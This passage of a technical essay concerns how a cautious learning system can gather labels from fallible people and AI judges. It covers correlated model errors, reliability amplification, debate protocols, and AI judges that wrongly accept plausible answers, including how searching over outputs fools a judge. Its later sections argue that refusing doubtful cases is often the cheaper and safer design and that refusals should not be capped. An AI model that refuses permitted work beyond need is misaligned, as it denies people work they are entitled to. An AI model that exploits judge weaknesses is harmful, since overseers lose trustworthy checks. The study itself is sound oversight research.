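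In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. A learner that used only unanimous labels with this error rate would still have the true rule after twenty queries about 15% of the time.

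Even with access to the correct answers, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would achieve. The models shared habits such as calling too many pairs contradictory. Some of their errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. That would not help a learner that follows one owner, since she may not share the reading that nine models agree on.

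### Christiano's vote among three

Christiano noted in 2016, while working on amplified answers, that small failure rates compound. If an answer depends on ten helpers and each has a 1% chance of failing badly, the whole answer fails almost 10% of the time. After a few rounds of building new models from such groups, failure could become nearly certain. He called the task of bringing the failure rate back down reliability amplification.

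His proposal was to take three copies of the model, let them talk, and have each suggest an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If the failure rate ε is 1%, two or more copies will fail only about 0.03% of the time. The difficult case is one bad copy and two good ones. If the good copies cannot recognize each other's suggestions as good, the choice is random and the overall failure rate stays at about ε. If they can do so reliably, the rate falls to about 3ε².

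Even in this best case, the starting failure rate matters. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the rate by ten, and each round of voting then squares it and triples the result. A model that starts at 1% rises to 10% and then falls to about 3%, while one that starts at 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. The cycle lowers the failure rate only if it starts below about 0.33%.

Christiano pointed out several reasons this is harder than ordinary error correction. Good copies may fail to agree because there may be many good answers, though this matters less for a disambiguation query, which has only a few possible labels. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others might sway the discussion. And a copy that spends its time judging suggestions has less time to think about the case.

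A commenter made the more basic objection that a copy may be very likely to fail on some questions, whereas the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on any given input. If 90% of people like the dog's owner would call the mirrored dog healthy, a majority of three would be wrong 97% of the time, so voting would make this label worse. The commenter then answered their own objection by noting that such inputs belong to a separate problem, which Christiano called security amplification, where the aim is to make bad inputs harder to find.

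Christiano suggested addressing that problem by asking about random variants of a case and treating a person's reaction as one piece of evidence among several. Variants of the mirrored dog might help if some mentioned a meal. If they changed only the dog's breed or colour, the owner would make the same mistake each time.

### Whether intersecting predictors multiplies safety

A similar dispute arose in the online discussion that produced the mirrored dog. One of the people behind the argument about self-extending learners suggested strengthening a 99% safety guarantee by training several predictors on the same data and accepting a case only if all of them accept it. If their errors were independent, a second predictor would cut a 1% chance of a wrong yes to 0.01%. He anticipated the objection that predictors trained on the same data would share errors, and proposed giving each one a different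 sensor, such as a camera, a laser scanner or a microphone.

Another participant replied with a counterexample. Each case is a number x between 0 and 1, and the true answer is "yes" when x is at most 0.5. Every predictor wrongly outputs "yes" when x is between 0.50 and 0.51. Below 0.5, each outputs "yes" or "no" at random, so the predictors differ. Each predictor, and any combination of them, outputs a wrong "yes" on only 1% of cases.

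The arithmetic is even worse than the original discussion of the example indicates. If each predictor accepts a random half of the true instances, every extra predictor removes about half of the remaining good cases but none of the bad ones.

| Predictors that must all agree | Good cases accepted, % of all cases | Bad cases accepted, % of all cases | Share of accepted cases that are bad, % |
|---|---|---|---|
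| 1 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 95 |

Such a bad case would be rare with real predictors. Intersecting them never adds a wrong yes, and it helps when their mistakes differ. But the example shows that we cannot infer the safety of the combination from the safety of each predictor, even if the predictors look very different from one another.

The same participant added that no two sensors are completely independent, since the same laws of physics govern all of them. The mirrored dog would look and bark like a healthy dog and have the same measurements, so the camera, the scanner and the microphone would all fail to detect the problem. A sensor that tested whether the dog's enzymes could digest a biscuit would be more useful than many more cameras.

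*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on combining several models with the option to abstain, assumes that an adversary controls fewer than half of the models. Its guarantees depend on how much the good models overlap, and it leaves open how to obtain good models. For labels, the problem becomes finding a majority of answerers who don't share the owner's mistake.

### Why average accuracy misleads

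A learner asks about the cases where its surviving rules disagree, and the owner may be less accurate on those than on ordinary cases. Suppose she labels 10,000 dogs and gets 9,900 right. The surviving rules disagree about 200 of the dogs, and 80 of her 100 mistakes are among them. She is 99% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on the cases the learner would ask about. The fact-checking AI in the study by Jain and colleagues showed a similar drop in accuracy on the sentences where its own attempts disagreed most.

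Some statistical guarantees have the same weakness. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels that, under certain assumptions, contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider this insufficient when even one error could be very harmful. One of the assumptions is, roughly, that the old and new cases could have come in any order, and it fails when the learner seeks out unusual cases. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that starts disguising its tanks once it learns that a classifier is in use.

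Once the learner has its labels, a planner searches the plans it accepts for the one that scores best on some other measure, such as cost or speed. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then makes extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper. If one accepted plan in a million is bad, a random choice will almost never pick it, but a planner that minimizes cost will pick it every time if the flaw makes it the cheapest.

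Searching less hard can reduce this danger. A quantilizer, which Taylor and colleagues also describe, picks at random from the top 1% of possible actions. If a million plans are accepted and only the top-ranked one is bad, it would choose the bad one on average once in 10,000 attempts. This protects against a few wrongly accepted plans, but it doesn't help much if a deleted rule has let in thousands of them.

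Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selection directly. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the same model judged them without running any tests. When the system took one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the system took the judge's top choice out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap grew because searching through more programs turned up more that the judge wrongly accepted, even though nobody had trained the model to fool the judge.

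The same thing can happen to a system that tries again after each rejection. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, describe one in which AI checkers vote on each output, and the system generates new outputs until enough checkers approve one. Raising the threshold lowers the failure rate but requires more attempts. Suppose a panel approves 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If half the outputs are good, only about 5% of the approved ones will be bad. On a hard request where just 1% are good, about 85% of the approved outputs will be bad. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests would therefore greatly understate the failure rate on hard ones.

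### AI judges that accept too much

In Zhou's main experiment, a small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems without room to reason, so only about a fifth of its answers were right. The same model then judged those answers without an answer key. It accepted 65% of the wrong ones and rejected only about 4% of the right ones, so nearly all its mistakes were false acceptances.

Training the model to write answers that the judge would accept made this worse. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, whose vote had to be unanimous, accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs and 65% on average. The judges were fooled together somewhat more often than chance would predict, but each had become so easy to fool that independent judges with the same error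 rates would still have accepted about 47% in the most favourable run.

Zhou proves a general limit on such panels. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, then so is the panel, under any voting method in which an extra yes can never turn acceptance into rejection. Majority and unanimity are both such methods. If every judge is almost certain to accept a wrong answer, the panel is too. The panel can avoid this only if at least one judge checks something other than plausibility.

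Making the judge commit to its own answer first did this. Zhou compared two instructions on a sample of 128 problems. A judge told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, although the proposed answer was in view throughout. If the judge's own answer is truly independent of the proposed one, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. This gives a simple limit:

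wrong-yes rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so an independent judge's rate could not exceed 7%. A rate of 71.9% therefore means that the proposed answer was influencing the judge's calculations.

The remedy works only for a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, committing first reduced the gap for a larger judge from 38 to 23 points, but slightly increased it for the smallest judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The dog's owner is like the smallest judge, because her own answer about the mirrored dog is wrong and the limit on her wrong-yes rate for that case is 100%.

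Elasky and colleagues found a similar bias towards acceptance in their experiments with critics. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented objections to right ones. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points but barely changed its rate of rejecting right ones. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, instead rejected too many right answers when it saw them without the critic's input, and the critic's opening statement made it 33 points more likely to accept them.

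Elasky and colleagues treat wrong yeses as the more serious error, because they teach a model in training that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong no only withholds a reward. That is reasonable for training by reward, but it doesn't carry over to a learner that deletes rules, as the transplant dog shows. Telling an answerer to be suspicious would therefore be a risky way to correct its bias. In one of the pairings Elasky and colleagues studied, the judge had instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and check the answer independently. In the rounds they examined where it had overruled both debaters and rejected an answer, it had often invented counterexamples, some with arithmetic errors, and each of those rejections would have been a wrong no.

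### Lowering a rule's weight instead of deleting it

The learner can also protect itself by never deleting a rule. It gives each rule a weight, and after each label it multiplies that weight by 1 − e if the rule agreed with the label and by e if it disagreed, where e is the learner's estimate of how often labels are wrong. It then rescales the weights to add up to 100%, and accepts a case only if the rules that accept it have at least a set share of the total weight, such as 99%.

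This example uses rules A, B and C again, with equal weights and an estimated error rate of 10%. The owner again calls the mirrored dog healthy.

| After this label | Weight of A, % | Weight of B, % | Weight of C, % | Weight in favour of accepting the mirrored dog, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Mirrored dog: "healthy" (wrong) | 47.4 | 5.3 | 47.4 | 94.7 |
| Transplant dog: "healthy" (right) | 81.8 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
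| Dog allergic to all food for sale: "not healthy" (right) | 47.4 | 47.4 | 5.3 | 52.6 |
| A second such dog: "not healthy" (right) | 9.9 | 89.0 | 1.1 | 11.0 |

The learner never accepts the mirrored dog because its support never reaches 99%. B also recovers, because the owner understands the allergic dogs' problem and answers correctly about them. If the learner had used outright deletion, the first label would have removed B permanently.

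This protection depends on the estimate of e. If the learner assumes that only one label in a thousand is wrong, the first label reduces B's weight to 0.05%, and the learner accepts the mirrored dog at once. With these three rules and a threshold of 99%, any estimate below about 2% has that effect. Too high an estimate is safer, but the learner then needs more correct labels. At 10%, three are enough to favour B over a single rival by more than 99 to 1, while at 30% it takes six. Designers should therefore estimate e from cases like the learner's queries, and choose a high value if they have to guess.

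Repeated mistakes cause the same trouble even when the estimate is right on average. If three people all call the mirrored dog healthy and the learner counts their answers as independent, B's weight falls to 0.07% and the learner lets the dog in. The learner would do better to count the panel as one answerer, with an error rate no lower than the rate at which its members are wrong together. If that rate is 3%, a unanimous wrong yes leaves B's weight at 1.5%, just enough to keep the dog out.

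The owner could still repeat her mistake on a different query. If she also calls a mirrored cat healthy, and the candidate rules cover both animals, the learner will treat this as new evidence and B will drop to 0.05%. To avoid this, the learner could ask for the reason behind each label and count labels that share a reason as one piece of evidence. If she says that both animals' organs look fine, both labels rest on the same belief, which may be false.

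## What answers cost and which queries deserve them

Repeating questions, asking for reasons and waiting for later labels to correct earlier ones make a learner safer, but they take up people's time. The total time depends on how many questions the learner asks and how long each answer takes, and reducing one can easily increase the other.

### A thousand questions or ten

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 food additives makes dogs ill, and each of the learner's candidate rules names a different one. The simplest KWIK learner waits for cases to arrive. When a meal with a single additive arrives, one rule rejects it and the others accept it, so the learner asks whether the meal is safe. Li and colleagues show in *Knows What It Knows* that such a learner asks at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules, because every answer eliminates at least one rule. Here the limit is 1,023, and the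 learner reaches it if every additive it asks about is harmless.

A learner that can invent cases needs only ten questions. It first makes up a meal with 512 of the additives and asks whether that meal would make a dog ill. Either answer eliminates half the rules, and each later question halves the remaining rules again, so only one is left after the tenth.

But nobody has ever served a dog 512 additives at once. Over the ten questions, the meals contain 512 + 256 + ... + 1 = 1,023 additives, so an owner who goes through the ingredients one by one has as much to think about as before. Her mistakes also do more damage. If she has a 0.1% chance of judging any harmless additive harmful, she will misjudge a harmless meal of 512 about 40% of the time, and that one answer rules out the right rule along with 511 others. A laboratory test of the whole meal would avoid this, because one result covers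 every ingredient.

Many concepts probably behave similarly. Rules that agree on every ordinary example may split evenly only on a case that combines many unusual features, and such a case is hard to picture. A learner that minimizes the number of questions could therefore need an assisted or debated answer to each one.

Sometimes no case splits the possible rules in half. Li and colleagues describe a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain instigator is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The most informative first question is whether a fight would break out among a group of ten patrons, but the answer is yes for only 100 of those pairs. If the answer is no, 280 pairs remain.

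Taylor and colleagues mention another kind of question, in which the learner shows a person one of its rules and asks for a counterexample. This can speed up learning exponentially, but they think people may need more transparent rules to find counterexamples efficiently. If the learner showed the dog's owner the rule "a dog is healthy if its organs look normal", she would have to think of the mirrored dog herself.

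These counts all assume that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) point out in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* that methods based on halving can settle on the wrong rule when none of the candidates fits perfectly. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed KWIK learning to allow for this case in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, and found that learning could be substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues warn that this relaxed version may need exponentially many labels. If the number doubled with each feature, 30 features would take about a billion labels.

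### What a debate asks of its judge

Suppose the ten hard questions go to debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the transcript and original input that the judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Their method treats the route to a verdict as a circuit of s simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads its claimed output and two inputs. This gives the bound

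debate query complexity ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is 43 bits. There is also a minimum, because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the last, can follow only about a million different paths. A verdict that depends on all of a million input bits therefore needs about 20. The paper gives "around 20" as the practical figure for an input of that size, however complex the problem. That seems too low in general, because the upper bound grows with the circuit, but 43 bits is still very few.

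The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters and doesn't count the work of producing Alice's trillion-entry transcript. Most of the 43 bits only specify where the judge should look, which software could handle. The last step requires only logic, not a judgment such as whether a dog is healthy. The paper leaves open how much effort it takes to answer questions about human values.

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does count human judgments. Each run of the debate puts at most one question to a person, but Bob may choose a part of Alice's argument that happens to be true and miss her lie. Li and colleagues prove that he stays on the trail of the lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ at each level, where ρ measures how sensitive the verdict is to errors in its parts. A debate with d levels therefore catches a lie with a probability of at least

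1/ρᵈ

When two thirds of the studies support a claim, ρ is 4. In a debate with five such levels, one run might have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and a 99% chance of catching it could take 4,714 runs. That is a lot of human judgments for one label, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so needed to check everything if each claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues note that the earlier doubly-efficient protocol could need only one human judgment, but its debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion endpoints themselves.

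The number of runs needed to check an answer also depends on the answer. A "yes" that rests on ten conditions has a ρ of 10, while a "no" that rests on one failed condition has a ρ of 1. With two levels of such claims, a 99% chance of catching a lie takes up to 459 runs for the "yes" and one run for the "no".

The single judgment in the doubly-efficient protocol assumes that people always answer the same question in the same way. When answers vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the judge ask about the disputed step r times. K again limits how far small shifts in human judgment can move the verdict:

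D = 150K, rounded up

r = 192 × D² × ln 100

When K is 1, r is about 19.9 million. At ten seconds per judgment, one disputed step would take about 55,000 hours of work. Even then, the theorem guarantees the right verdict only three times in five, so a judge who wanted more certainty would have to repeat the whole debate and take the majority verdict.

The number is so large because the judge must detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's estimate of what people would say. It also reflects a loose inequality in the proof. *Knows What It Knows* gives a tighter formula for estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, to within ε and with a probability δ of failure:

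number of flips = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With the precision this step of the proof needs, the formula gives about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the theorem with different constants, and tell readers to trust those constants if in doubt. The 19.9 million is therefore the number of answers this printed proof requires, and a practical debate could settle for much less precision. An estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 answers.

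People would supply these judgments only while the debaters were in training. After that, Alice's answer would stand unless Bob objected. The human effort spent on training could then serve many later queries, but the debaters would have to predict human judgments about unusual cases. They are likely to have the least training on those cases, as is true of any predictor that is only occasionally checked against real judgments.

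### When it is cheaper to refuse

The following figures are invented to illustrate how a learner might choose between kinds of answer. Each mistake costs 10,000 units, and the total cost is the cost of the answer plus the expected cost of mistakes.

| Kind of answer | Price | Chance of a mistake, % | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,001 |
| Assisted | 10 | 8 | 800 | 810 |
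| Debated | 100 | 3 | 300 | 400 |

The debate is the cheapest option once the cost of possible mistakes is included, even though its price is a hundred times that of the unaided answer. If a mistake cost between 75 and 1,800, the assisted answer would be cheapest overall, and below 75 the unaided answer would be.

The learner can also refuse the case and lose only its usefulness. Suppose an odd new burrito is worth 20 units to the person who wants it. A debate over whether it counts as a burrito isn't worth holding if it would lose 400 units in total, 300 of them from expected mistakes. A conservative learner should therefore refuse without asking when the case is worth less than the total loss from the best available answer. If only half of such cases are good, a refusal loses half the usefulness on average, so the case has to be worth more than 800 units to justify a debate.

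Refusal looks even better with more realistic error rates. People in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, and at that rate a debated answer would total 4,340. Starting with a cheap answer and paying for a better one only when the person is unsure would save money, as routing by confidence did in the fact-checking study. But it would not have bought a better answer in the case of the mirrored dog, because the owner was sure.

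The losses from recurring questions are harder to estimate. If the learner refuses a case worth 50 units nine times, it loses 450, whereas the expected loss from a single debated answer is 400. The debated answer is therefore better, provided somebody notices a mistake the first time it does harm. But harm can be hard to detect, as with the mirrored dog, which looked normal even at its autopsy. If nobody noticed and the learner made the same mistake all nine times, the expected loss would be 100 + 3% of 90,000, or 2,800.

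Someone also has to measure the error rates in the table. By a standard formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, by Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), estimating a 3% error rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 291 cases with trusted labels. They tested whether AI judges could reduce the number of human labels needed to measure a model's accuracy. Across 56 pairings of a judge with a model, the judge reduced the number of labels needed in six on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images, even under idealized assumptions. People first have to measure the judge's errors, which also takes labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet relying on it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every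 answer would have been nearly as accurate.

A learner can also learn from corrections to its refusals. Suppose "healthy" means meeting every condition in some subset of 40 possible conditions. According to *Knows What It Knows*, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2²⁰ answers, about a million, to learn such a concept, because it has to see enough unhealthy dogs to find out which conditions matter. A learner that answers "no" when it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them healthy dogs it rejected. Each time somebody points one out, it drops every condition that dog failed.

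This suits a conservative learner well, since it already refuses doubtful cases and needs to hear only about the good ones it has wrongly refused. People will probably notice those without being shown invented examples. But the original danger remains. If the owner complained that the learner had wrongly refused the mirrored dog, the learner would drop the condition about food.

### Cheap and expensive labellers

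Zhang and Chaudhuri studied a learner that can query either of two people. In their example, a physician gives expensive, reliable labels for medical images, while a medical resident gives cheap labels that are sometimes wrong. The learner trains a second classifier to predict where the two would differ. It queries the physician when this classifier predicts a difference and the resident otherwise.

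If that second classifier wrongly predicts a disagreement, the learner asks a physician unnecessarily. Wrongly predicting agreement is more serious, because the resident's mistake goes into the training data and biases the result, however many labels the learner collects. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore first keep these more serious errors below a strict limit, then try to send fewer cases to the physician. They also train the second classifier only on cases where the surviving rules disagree. If those make up 2% of all cases, it needs roughly a fiftieth as many physician labels.

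With high probability, the final rule predicts the physician's labels almost as well as the best rule available. In the worst case, the method needs about as many physician labels as learning from the physician alone. It needs fewer when the resident agrees with the physician on a fair share of the cases near the concept's boundary. Disambiguation queries come from near that boundary, where an unaided person seems least likely to agree with an expert.

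The guarantee also requires that some available classifier can predict the disagreements well. Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, remove this requirement. Their learner starts from the cheap labels and corrects them with occasional expert ones. For a rule h and a case x, it estimates the rule's error as

[h(x) ≠ cheap label] + w × ([h(x) ≠ expert label] − [h(x) ≠ cheap label])

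Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the learner didn't ask the expert, w is 0. If it did, w is 1 divided by the probability of asking, so when it asks about one case in ten, each correction counts ten times. The correction is zero when the two labels agree.

The learner regularly checks the cheap labeller against the expert and stops using the cheap labels if they don't help. Even if the cheap labeller always misleads, the number of expert queries stays on the same order as it would be without the cheap labeller. In tests on distorted images of handwritten digits, the method needed fewer expert labels to reach the same accuracy.

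In exchange, the analysis assumes that the cheap labeller's error rate doesn't vary much among the cases the rules still disagree about. The dog's owner doesn't meet this condition. She might be right about nearly every transplant or allergy but wrong about every mirrored animal, and occasional checks across all these cases would make her look reliable.

Both papers also treat the expert's label as the standard of truth. The learner following the dog's owner has no such expert, because nobody it can ask knows both the chemistry and what she means by "healthy". Zhang and Chaudhuri list earlier work closer to this situation, where teachers know about different areas and the learner estimates who is good at what. Some of these methods fit a separate model to each person's labels, and others measure how well each person does on each category. In 2015, nobody knew in general when such methods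 settle on the right rule or need fewer labels. For the mirrored dog, it would be simpler to send the chemistry questions to a biochemist and the others to the owner.

### Waiting, and the temptation to stop checking

The ten questions about additives must be asked one at a time, because each new meal depends on the last answer. If a debated answer takes a day, the learner waits ten days. The learner could instead number the additives from 0 to 1,023 in binary and make up all ten meals at the start, one for each binary position, containing the additives with a 1 in that position. The ten answers, read as binary digits, give the number of the harmful additive. Ten people could answer on the same day, but each meal would contain 512 additives, so together they would have to judge 5,120, about five times as many as before.

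Waiting can also use up the value of the case. If a plan is worth 500 units today and loses 20 a day, a six-day debate adds 120 units of lost value to the 400 it already uses. The total of 520 is more than the plan was worth, so the learner might as well refuse. But refusing means doing nothing, which isn't always tolerable. If the dog needs an operation tonight, it could die if the learner refuses every plan, and a quick assisted answer may be better than an excellent one next week.

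The people who run a learner that often refuses will feel pressure to make it refuse less. Suppose it turns away 300 plans a month, of which 297 would have been fine and three would have lost 10,000 each. If each good plan is worth 50, the refusals lose 14,850 but prevent losses of 30,000, so they are worth it. But the staff see the 297 good plans turned away and not the three losses that were prevented. After a few months, they could easily lower the threshold or start counting a missing answer as a "yes".

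They could send the refused plans to an assisted person instead, and use her answers only to decide those plans, not to delete rules. At the prices in the table, this would cost 3,000. If she had an 8% error rate on every kind of plan, her mistakes would add losses of about 1,200 on good plans and 2,400 on bad ones, for a total of roughly 6,600. But if the three bad plans were of the kind she always gets wrong, as the mirrored dog was, the total would be over 34,000, more than twice the total for refusing everything.

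A fixed limit on refusals would be worse. KWIK learning limits how often the learner can say "I don't know" even when the right rule isn't among the candidates, and its predictions may then be wrong. A conservative learner should be free to keep refusing. To show the staff what the refusals achieve, it could send a random tenth of the refused plans to debate. That would cost 3,000 a month and include a bad plan about once every three or four months.
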